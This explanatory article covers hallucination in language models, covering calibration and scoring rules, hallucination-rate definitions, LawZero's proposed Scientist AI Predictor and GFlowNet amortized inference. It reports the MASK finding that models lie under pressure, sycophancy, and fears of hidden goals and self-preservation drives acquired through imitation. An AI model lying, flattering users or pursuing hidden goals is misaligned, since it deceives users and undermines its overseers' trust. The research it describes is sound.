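# Hallucination in language models: training a separate estimator of truth, or changing how the model behaves

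## What a hallucination is, and how a probability of truth is graded

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the text true or false, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining supplies only positive examples of fluent language. In post-training, developers train the model to answer questions and follow instructions, partly by using examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when human or automatic graders score them well.

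A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The answers were plausible because each was a real date in the requested format, and none expressed doubt. "I'm not sure, possibly June" would also have been wrong about the month, but it would not have been a hallucination, because the reader would have known to check it.

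Researchers have not settled on this meaning. The field took the word from machine translation and summarization, where it meant output that the source text did not support, even if it was true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, but a researcher testing general knowledge might not. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major venues from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination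 from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

A model may also copy a person's error that appears often in its training text or in a document the user has pasted in. Copied and invented errors look alike in the output, and many tests count them together, but they need different remedies because cleaning the data would remove only the copied ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model pretrained on text with no errors would still produce false output about facts that have no pattern to learn, such as birthdays.

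Lying is a separate problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as stating what one believes to be false, with the intent that someone accept it as true. The benchmark treats the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as the model's belief. It then puts the model under pressure, for example by asking it to write something that the truth would undermine, and checks whether the model contradicts that belief. The ten models in the main ranking, all from early 2025 or before, lied in about 27% to 63% of cases. Across a wider set of models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Giving a model more knowledge therefore does not automatically stop it from lying.

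### The probability of a sentence and the probability that it is true

A language model assigns a probability to any string of words by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence can't be read as its confidence that the sentence is true, because one fact has many wordings and they divide the probability among themselves. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". Where either would be a correct answer, each takes probability from the other, and a wrong answer with no synonyms can get a higher probability than either. Longer sentences also tend to get lower probabilities, because each extra word multiplies in another number no larger than one. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) considers a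 model that can report a coin toss as "Heads" or as "The coin landed on Heads". The split in probability between those two strings reflects habits of phrasing and is unrelated to the coin.

In principle, adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would solve those problems. But the total would still be the probability that people *write* the claim in that setting, and people write mistakes, jokes, advertisements and lies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the example "AI will never surpass humans". Finding that sentence in the training data shows that someone wrote it, but not whether it is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the record that someone said something a communication act. They use the distinction between someone making a claim and the claim being true to design their Scientist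 AI Predictor, a proposed truth estimator that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

A text generator and a truth estimator handle an unknown birthday differently. Suppose a woman's date of birth appears nowhere in the training data. A text generator asked for the date has to produce one, unless post-training has taught it to decline, because text of that form continues with a date. Ignoring leap years, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A truth estimator is instead asked whether she was born on a given date, such as 10 September. It can answer 1/365, about 0.27%, and nobody with the same information could do better. Its answers for all 365 dates would add up to 1, with no date rated more likely than another.

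The generator may have as much information as the estimator. A well-pretrained model could spread its probability over the dates just as evenly. But to generate text, it has to draw one date, and the sentence "She was born on 10 September" does not show that 364 other dates were possible.

### Grading a probability

A single outcome can't show that an estimate of 70% was bad, so graders look at many estimates together. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise at every other level. For example, it should rain on about three in ten of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

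The most common single grade is the Brier score. For one claim, it is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score for a batch is the average, and lower is better. The example below compares five invented estimates with those of a forecaster who says 40% every time.

| Claim | Stated probability | True? | Squared error | Squared error at a constant 40% |
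|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Danube flows through Budapest | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Mercury is the smallest planet in the solar system | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 70% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon with the naked eye | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Spiders are insects | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.128** | **0.240** |

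Sydney accounts for most of the penalty in the fourth column, because squaring gives confident mistakes more weight. If the forecaster had rounded the same five judgments to yes or no, the penalty for Sydney would have been a full point and the average would have risen to 0.20.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim with probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only when *p* equals *q*. A grading method is called a proper scoring rule if reporting one's actual belief gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. It is harsher than the Brier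 score because giving 0% to a true claim incurs an infinite penalty. Plain accuracy is not strictly proper, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes. It counts any probability from 50% up as a yes, so 51% and 99% earn the same mark and the forecaster has no incentive to distinguish between them.

The forecaster who gives every claim 40% is perfectly calibrated, because two of the five claims are true, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which two. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* has a better example, in which forecasters give each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave a probability of becoming Pope. Saying 1% every time is perfectly calibrated. A more discerning forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. That forecaster's calibration is worse, since one in five of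 the "10%" cardinals was elected, but the forecasts are more useful to anyone who wants to know about the next Pope. The discerning forecaster also has a slightly better Brier score, by direct calculation about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the constant forecaster.

So besides being calibrated, estimates need to separate true claims from false ones, which forecasters call discrimination. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing and constant forecasts both get 0.5. The five estimates in the table, including the one for Sydney, together get a perfect 1.0 because both true claims have higher probabilities than all three false ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026)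 adds that there is a tradeoff between them, since calibration is harder to maintain when predictions are more informative.

Current models can rank claims by how likely they are to be true fairly well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models experimental results from published biology and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true, so answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were no better than 0.25 because their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Remapping a model's stated probabilities with a fitted curve corrected much of the miscalibration and left the ranking unchanged.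 Fitting the curve requires claims already known to be true or false.

The 1/365 for the stranger's birthday is also a base rate, and it is the best available answer for her. Einstein's birthday appears often in the training text. A truth estimator that still assigned 1/365 to every date for him would be calibrated, but useless for telling his actual birthday from any other date.

### Three rates, and a fourth number with several meanings

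Most tests of hallucination sort a model's replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions (replies such as "I don't know"), rather than asking for probabilities. Their shares of all the questions are called the accuracy, the error rate and the abstention rate, and they add up to 100%. Any one of these rates can mislead on its own. OpenAI published all three for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below are calculated from those figures by division.

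| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention rate | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The error rate alone would be no more reliable, because a model that declined every question would have an error rate of zero. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks about entities drawn from a knowledge graph, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% of the questions and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%.

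The term "hallucination rate" has no fixed denominator. OpenAI uses it for the error rate, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does the same, but also reports the share of wrong answers among the questions answered, to be read alongside how many the model answered. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 hard factual questions, divides the wrong answers by all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. This is a useful measure of how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, but it is easy to misread. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates in the test, at 26%. Its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, more than it got right.

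*PhantomBench* (2026) uses another denominator: questions about terms and entities that do not exist, where any substantive answer is a fabrication. Fabrication rates ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3. A low rate can come from a general reluctance to answer, since the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. A claim that some method "halves hallucination" therefore means little without the denominator and the changes in the other two rates.

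### Four diagnoses

People who try to reduce hallucination disagree about its cause, so they propose different remedies. Some think the model learned what people say rather than what is true. Others think it lacks evidence that the right documents could provide. A third group thinks the model internally represents some of its uncertainty, but its answers don't express it. OpenAI's researchers stress that tests and training reward guessing.

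All four explanations can be partly right, even about a single invented birthday. For some errors, a quick check narrows them down. Kim and colleagues rephrase a question about ten times without adding hints. If any rephrasing brings out the correct answer, the model already had the information, so missing evidence cannot be the whole explanation. If none does, the model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but not produce it in response to those wordings.

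## A separate model trained to say how likely a statement is to be true

If language models hallucinate because they learned what people say rather than what is true, one remedy is to train a separate model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, have proposed such a model, called the Scientist AI Predictor.

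In their view, neither stage of a language model's training gives it an output that means "this is true". In pretraining, the model learns to continue text as people would, and people are sometimes mistaken or lying. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that set out the research plan, considers a prompt containing the words "only make true statements". People given that instruction still sometimes lie or make mistakes, so the model sometimes will too. Post-training adds another problem. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that developers train models to be good assistants, that a good assistant aims to please, and that this leads to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

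Bengio and colleagues mainly want to keep AI systems from acquiring hidden goals, and hallucination is a side issue for them. People usually write because they want something, so a model that imitates their writing may also imitate drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human ratings then rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. They call the result they fear implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified. They call an answer honest if it depends only on the data, the starting assumptions and the kind of model, and not on the answer's effects, though an honest answer can still be wrong.

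*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats wrong answers mainly as a problem of overconfidence. Several explanations often fit the same data equally well, and ordinary training does not push a network to keep more than one of them. Suppose two equally good explanations disagree about whether an action is harmful. A network that has settled on one of them will report a probability of harm near 0% or near 100%, although the evidence supports about 50%. The invented birthday has a different cause, which is that the model has to write down a single date. The Predictor is meant to avoid both problems. It would report a probability instead of a date, and its training should push it to average over all the explanations that remain plausible.

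### Sorting what was observed from what was said

The first step is to rewrite the training data, which Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization. It sorts every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation records a measured value, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that someone said something, along with the source, place of publication and date. Even text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", can be recorded this way, because it can be true that a particular person said it. Anything that isn't clearly a factual observation becomes a communication act, so most ordinary text would too.

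The paper's example is a claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², which would explain why dropped objects meet the ground on a flat Earth without gravity. A language model would train on this sentence in the same way as on a sentence from a physics textbook. The Scientist AI pipeline would instead record that the Society's FAQ made the claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) makes the same point about Ptolemy, who was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth but did write it.

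The border between factual records and communication acts is less clear than the definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual record, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are conclusions that scientists drew from many measurements, rather than single measurements or theorems. But the 2026 design treats communicated scientific theories as communication acts, so that the Predictor isn't bound to the current consensus. Somebody therefore has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to treat as facts.

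Entering a false claim as a factual record does more damage than entering a true statement as a mere claim. The mathematics treats every factual record as certainly true, so no later evidence could lower its probability. Other evidence can still raise the probability of a true statement entered as a claim. This is a good reason to treat statements as communication acts by default. The paper also recommends checking the data for suspicious observations, and abstaining more often where sorting statements into facts and claims may have introduced errors.

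### What the Predictor should match

The Predictor takes a statement *y* and a context *x*, and returns Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. In an example from LawZero, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05.

The number it should return is a posterior, which is what a starting belief (the prior) becomes once it takes the data into account:

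Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the dataset of *n* records, P₀ is the prior, Pₙ is the posterior, and the dot stands for any statement. The prior covers a vast range of causal models, or theories, which are programs that describe what causes what, and it favors short ones. Making a theory ten bits longer would divide its prior probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A theory gains probability if it makes the records likely. The correct answer to a query is the average of all the theories' answers, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

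For a single claim, each new piece of evidence changes the odds by one multiplication:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Bengio and colleagues expect the Flat Earth claim to end up with a negligible probability because it doesn't fit with the bulk of the data. An example with invented odds shows how that could happen. The claim starts at even odds, which is generous. The Society would probably publish its FAQ entry whether or not the Earth was accelerating upward, so the entry doesn't change the odds. But falling objects accelerate at about 9.83 m/s² near the poles and 9.78 m/s² at the equator, and a flat Earth accelerating upward would give the same figure everywhere. If those measurements are 1,000 times more likely when the claim is false, the odds fall to 1 to 1,000 and the probability to about 0.1%.

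Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if someone flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Every copy in an ordinary language model's pretraining data would make the problem worse. With sorted data, they argue, the model would only learn more from the copies about the people who make the claim.

That depends on the Predictor learning that the copies have a common origin. Suppose each copy were 1% more likely to appear if the Earth were flat. A model that took 1,000 copies as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.01 a thousand times, a factor of about 21,000, which would raise the probability of a flat Earth from 0.1% to about 95%. The source and date in each record should help the Predictor learn which sources are unreliable and, in principle, which ones repeat each other, but they don't guarantee that it will.

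The 2026 paper doesn't commit to a particular training objective. It requires one, J, with the following property:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ

J is a penalty that equals zero only for the posterior, so it resembles a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. But the Brier score compares a forecast with an outcome that someone can look up, whereas calculating Pₙ exactly is generally infeasible, so training has to approximate it. The proposed method is amortized inference, in which a network learns to produce approximate answers quickly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that more computing power should bring the network closer to the single correct answer. If so, the Predictor would differ from the language models in the MASK tests, which were no more honest when developers had used more computing power.

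Training also has to ignore what happens after the Predictor answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the World Cup accurately. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then lose on purpose. To avoid teaching the Predictor anything similar, developers would train it only on a fixed dataset. They also couldn't choose between versions by looking at what happened after release.

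The main theorem in the 2026 paper, which concerns hidden goals, puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar penalties, and the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect the first number to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to make 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues give this figure only as an illustration, and say that neither number in the theorem can be computed directly in practice.

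The theorem doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An invented birthday is a mistake of this kind, so any claim that the design reduces hallucination depends on a separate argument that the Predictor will be accurate.

### Making "X is true" part of the explanation

If most records show only that somebody said something, a network could fit them by learning who says what, and training would do little to improve its answers to questions about the world. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that, whenever a query involves someone asserting X, the explanation include "X is true" as a latent variable. A latent variable is a quantity that the model has to infer because nobody observes it directly. A second component, the Explainer, proposes which latent variables to consider, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities.

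The Flat Earth Society might have written its FAQ entry because its members believe it, or because they need to explain why things fall. The rule requires the list of possible explanations to also include "the Earth is accelerating upward". The Predictor must give this statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the explanations fit the data. The same variable bears on satellite orbits and measurements of falling objects, so a high probability would make many other records harder to explain.

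The paper predicts that variables about the world will play a central role because they explain so much at once. If a chemical compound has some property, that fact can account for laboratory reports, textbook entries and translations of both, while a model without it would need a separate explanation for each. The state of the world also tends to cause people's beliefs, which affect what they write. The paper lists this as an assumption and leaves open whether the variable called "X is true" would track truth or only something that usually accompanies it, such as agreement among respected sources.

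A user could ask the trained model about the Flat Earth record in two ways. The model should give a probability near 100% to the statement that the Society's FAQ made the claim in 2025, and a probability near zero to the claim itself.

Before releasing either number, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate whether the release would raise the risk of harm. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the software returns "noprediction". This response means that the system has an estimate but is withholding it, unlike a language model's "I don't know", which indicates ignorance. The system would normally express ignorance through the probability itself, such as 1/365 that a stranger's birthday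 falls on a given date.

### How much caution the design guarantees

The part of the accuracy argument that bears most directly on hallucination is a guarantee about unwarranted confidence. Bengio and colleagues choose a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1 and count a query as a failure in either of two cases:

Q(*y* | *x*) > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ(*y* | *x*) < 1 − ρ

Q(*y* | *x*) < ρ/2 while Pₙ(*y* | *x*) > ρ

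With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a claim a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. It is epistemically cautious at that tolerance if the share of queries in use on which it fails shrinks toward zero as training continues. The invented cases below show which answers count as failures.

| Claim | Predictor's answer | Posterior | Failure at ρ = 0.1? |
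|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger was born on 10 September | 97% | 0.3% | Yes |
| A well-supported but unproven claim | 97% | 92% | No |
| The Earth orbits the Sun | 50% | 99.9% | No |
| A false claim that the data strongly support | 99% | 99% | No |

The answer about the Earth's orbit is useless, but it isn't overconfident. A Predictor that assigned 50% to every statement would never fail this test, much as a forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated. The paper's definition of an accurate Predictor therefore also requires it to approach the posterior and interpret statements as the user intended.

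The proof that the Predictor will become cautious starts from the fact that every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between the Predictor's answer and the posterior. In the first case, for example, one is above 1 − ρ/2 and the other is below 1 − ρ. The proof relies on the assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior: the share of queries with a gap larger than some amount δ goes to zero, and δ itself shrinks to zero. Once δ is smaller than ρ/2 (0.05 when ρ = 0.1), every failure has a gap larger than δ, so the share of failures goes to zero as well.

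The proposition shows that a Predictor close to the posterior on almost all queries will rarely be much more confident than the posterior. Nearly all the difficulty is in getting that close. The proposition gives no reason to think that a real training run will do so, and it doesn't establish how much computing power would be enough. Even a Predictor that met the condition could be overconfident about questions people seldom ask. The paper compares this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions. This exception is worrying for hallucination because users are least able to check the answers to obscure questions.

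The false claim in the last row of the table shows another limit. The guarantee is about how closely the Predictor matches the posterior, and the posterior can be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad, so even a Predictor that matched it perfectly would give some false statements a high probability.

A second proposition covers statements whose truth or falsity follows from the observed data. With enough data and computation, the Predictor's verdicts of "true", "false" or "unknown" should approach those of the posterior. The paper acknowledges that most statements aren't of this kind, and it recommends a safety margin for them. If the Predictor's answer is 15% and its error is at most 3 percentage points, the posterior lies between 12% and 18%. Using such a margin requires knowing the size of the error, and the paper leaves measuring it to future work.

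### Contested claims, and fields with little except claims

Some disputed sentences may not be true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" states a fact, and assigning it a probability of being true seems to assume that it does. Bengio and colleagues reply that their data can instead record "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'", which is true or false whatever one thinks about morality, so the Predictor can learn from it either way. They add that the Predictor is not guaranteed to arrive at moral truth, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value.

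This reply works for storing the sentence but not for explaining it. If the sentence counts as a claim, the rule about latent variables requires a variable for whether torture really is wrong. If it counts as an expression of preference, which is how the paper treats "Red is the best color", there is nothing for such a variable to represent. The sorting step would therefore require an answer to the question the reply was meant to avoid. The problem is narrow for hallucination, though, because questions about birthdays, citations and drug doses have definite answers.

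A more serious worry concerns fields where people have written a great deal and measured very little. The Predictor uses a special form of words, called factual syntax, for statements about the world itself. Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, most of the data would be communication acts. Much of what historians know about Julius Caesar, for example, comes from what people wrote. A Predictor trained on few examples of factual syntax in ancient history might not learn to use it properly there.

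The authors reply that the rule about "X is true" makes the Predictor practice factual syntax in every field, even those where nobody has recorded a direct observation. In some fields, medical studies, repeated experiments and formal proofs would also train it directly. They expect what it learns there to carry over to other subjects, because language builds new statements from familiar parts.

They describe these points as premises that need testing and suggest several tests. One is to give the Predictor the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, and check that it treats the two differently. Others would check whether its answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and whether it handles contradictions correctly. The most relevant test would use factual syntax for kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as claims. Until someone runs that test, the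 reply gives a reason to hope that factual syntax will carry over to such statements, but little evidence that it will.

### What exists so far

The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues reports no trained Predictor. It gives requirements for the data-sorting step but no algorithm, and leaves experiments on both sorting and caution to future work. It also argues, but doesn't test, that the sorted data keep all the information in ordinary training text, so a Predictor could in principle recover a language model's next-word predictions.

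As of early 2025, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, researchers had used the inference methods behind the plan to generate causal theories only in particular domains. Those theories were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading language models to produce. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on the Scientist AI is under way and that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales, but they give no results. They also say that getting accurate answers about what would happen if the Predictor gave a different output, which is part of the training, remains an open problem. None of these accounts includes a Brier score, an AUROC or a hallucination rate for any version of the system.

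An early version might not follow the full design. Under the 2025 plan, the researchers would fine-tune an existing language model in the short term to generate explanations and estimate the risk of harmful actions. In the longer term, they would train a new system from scratch so that it wouldn't inherit the tendencies of a model that imitates people. The 2026 paper likewise says that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, but that experiments with one could provide evidence about the approach. Those experiments would be easier to run, but if a fine-tuned model gave well-calibrated answers, its developers would still have to work out how much of the success came from the new training and how much from what the language model had already learned.

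## Averaging over explanations: how amortized inference would work

Bengio and colleagues plan to use amortized inference to approximate the Predictor's average over every theory that could explain its data. Researchers have been trying this part of the plan on ordinary language models since 2023.

### One claim, three explanations

Suppose a small trial reports that a new drug lowers blood pressure, and someone asks how likely a large, careful trial is to find the same. The answer depends on why the small trial got its result. The drug may work, or it may not, and the result came from luck or a flaw in the trial, such as patients knowing who was getting the drug. The numbers below are invented.

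| Explanation | Probability before the small trial | Chance of its result | Product | Weight | Chance that a large trial agrees | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works | 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| It doesn't work, and the small trial was sound | 80% | 5% | 0.04 | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| It doesn't work, and the small trial was flawed | 10% | 40% | 0.04 | 25% | 4% | 1% |
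| **Total** | 100% | | 0.16 | 100% | | **47%** |

Each product is the explanation's prior probability times the chance of the result if that explanation is right. Dividing the product by the total, 0.16, gives the explanation's weight, which is its posterior probability. The answer is the sum of the last column, 47%. In symbols, this is the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Here X is the claim, z runs over the explanations, and P(z) is the weight of each.

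"The drug works" is twice as likely as either rival, so a system that kept only the best explanation would answer 90%. But if the same situation came up many times, the large trial would agree only 47% of the time. The expected Brier score would be about 0.43 for answering 90% and about 0.25 for answering 47%. Keeping only the best explanation therefore does worse here than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25 without using any evidence.

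### Too many explanations to add up

If an explanation can be any passage of text, nobody can compute the sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ passages of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but a program can't identify the ones that matter without checking them.

Sampling avoids the full sum. A program that could draw explanations at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, would only need to average the claim's probability under a modest number of them. With 100 draws in the drug example, the typical error would be about 4 percentage points, and 400 draws would halve it. The number of draws needed depends on how much the claim's probability varies between explanations, not on how many explanations exist.

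It is hard to draw explanations in the right proportions. The product is easy to calculate for any one explanation, but turning it into a weight means dividing it by the sum of the products for all the explanations.

Language models run into this problem when they have to write something that fits what comes afterwards. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, give the example of a story that begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". A good middle would be "She ate a mouse". But a language model chooses each word on the basis of the words before it, so it could easily write a middle that suits the beginning and makes no sense with the ending. If X is the beginning, Z the middle and Y the ending, the aim is to sample Z from this posterior:

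p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y) ∝ p(XZY)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(XZY) is the probability the language model gives to the whole text. The sum in the denominator runs over every possible middle Z′. The same formula covers reasoning, where X is a question, Y is its answer and Z is the chain of thought that leads from X to Y.

An older family of methods, Markov chain Monte Carlo, doesn't need the unknown total because it steps from one explanation to another and compares only two at a time. It has to start again for every question, and Hu and colleagues add that good steps between texts are hard to design. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. A network trains on many questions until it writes explanations in roughly the right proportions, and a new question then takes only as much computation as generating some text. However, the proportions may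 be badly off for questions unlike those in training.

### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Hu and colleagues trained their samplers as generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. According to *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026), these date from 2021, and researchers soon applied them to discovering molecules and biological sequences. In these searches, a varied list of good candidates is more useful than many copies of the best one.

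A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and receives a reward for the finished object. Its training aims to make the probability of producing each object proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would favor whichever object has the highest reward. If the rewards are the three products in the drug example, a perfect GFlowNet would give "the drug works" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, while a perfect reward maximizer would give "the drug works" every time. The name comes from a comparison with water, which enters at one point, divides at each fork and flows out of each exit in proportion to the reward there.

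For text, the forks are choices of the next token, including the choice to stop. Hu and colleagues train with a penalty called subtrajectory balance, which compares pairs of places where a text could end. Suppose "She ate" would get a reward of 1 as a finished text and "She ate a mouse" would get 2. A model that has written "She ate" should then be twice as likely to add "a mouse" and stop as to stop immediately. The penalty for each pair is the squared difference between the logarithms of the reward ratio and the probability ratio, and the total penalty is the sum over all pairs in the text.

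The unknown total cancels out of these ratios, so training never has to calculate it. Because every text starts empty, getting all the ratios right would give each possible explanation its correct probability.

### What the 2023 experiments found

In a simple first test, Hu and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, asked GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The model gave some numbers much more often than others. Reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers but did not remove this skew, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training almost removed it. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 3.37 to 9.75·10⁻⁵.

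In this test, the researchers supplied the correct distribution. They point out that training the model on a list of random numbers would also have worked, and that GFlowNets are meant for problems where nobody has such a list.

In another test, the model had to classify movie reviews as objective or subjective after training on only 10 labeled examples. After GFlowNet training, it wrote 10 possible reasons for each new review, answered once for each reason and chose the most common answer. It was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 64.3% for conventional fine-tuning on the same examples. Combining the two methods gave 75.2%. The advantage disappeared with 50 labeled examples, where GFlowNet training scored 87.7% and conventional fine-tuning 89.7%.

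The share of votes could also have been read as a probability, so seven out of ten might mean 70%. Hu and colleagues suggest that future work use multiple samples to measure uncertainty, but they didn't test whether such probabilities would be calibrated.

The largest gains came in arithmetic. The model had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that could handle only two at a time, so it had to plan the steps. It learned from 50 worked demonstrations and 1,000 questions that came with answers but no steps. None of these had more than four numbers. PPO in the table is a standard reward-maximizing method.

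| Accuracy by method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (longer than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Conventional fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO did badly partly because GPT-J gave high probabilities to some wrong solutions, so PPO settled on sequences that earned high rewards but weren't valid instructions to the calculator. A sampler that draws from many solutions is less affected by a few bad ones. But the sampler still performed poorly without the demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding good solutions to learn from.

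### Later samplers, and what they measured

Researchers have applied GFlowNets to mathematical reasoning, puzzles and the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, according to a survey of related work in *GFlowPO* (2026). Most of the results measure whether models get more answers right, and few measure whether their probabilities are accurate.

Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, come closest to testing the value of averaging. They trained image-reading models to sample chains of reasoning and drew 5 or 10 chains for each question. They then compared keeping the highest-scoring answer with averaging over the chains to find the answer with the highest estimated probability. On MathVerse, a test of math problems presented as diagrams, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.7% with averaging and 26.5% with the highest-scoring answer.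 On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, it scored 54.9% with averaging and 47.3% with the highest-scoring answer.

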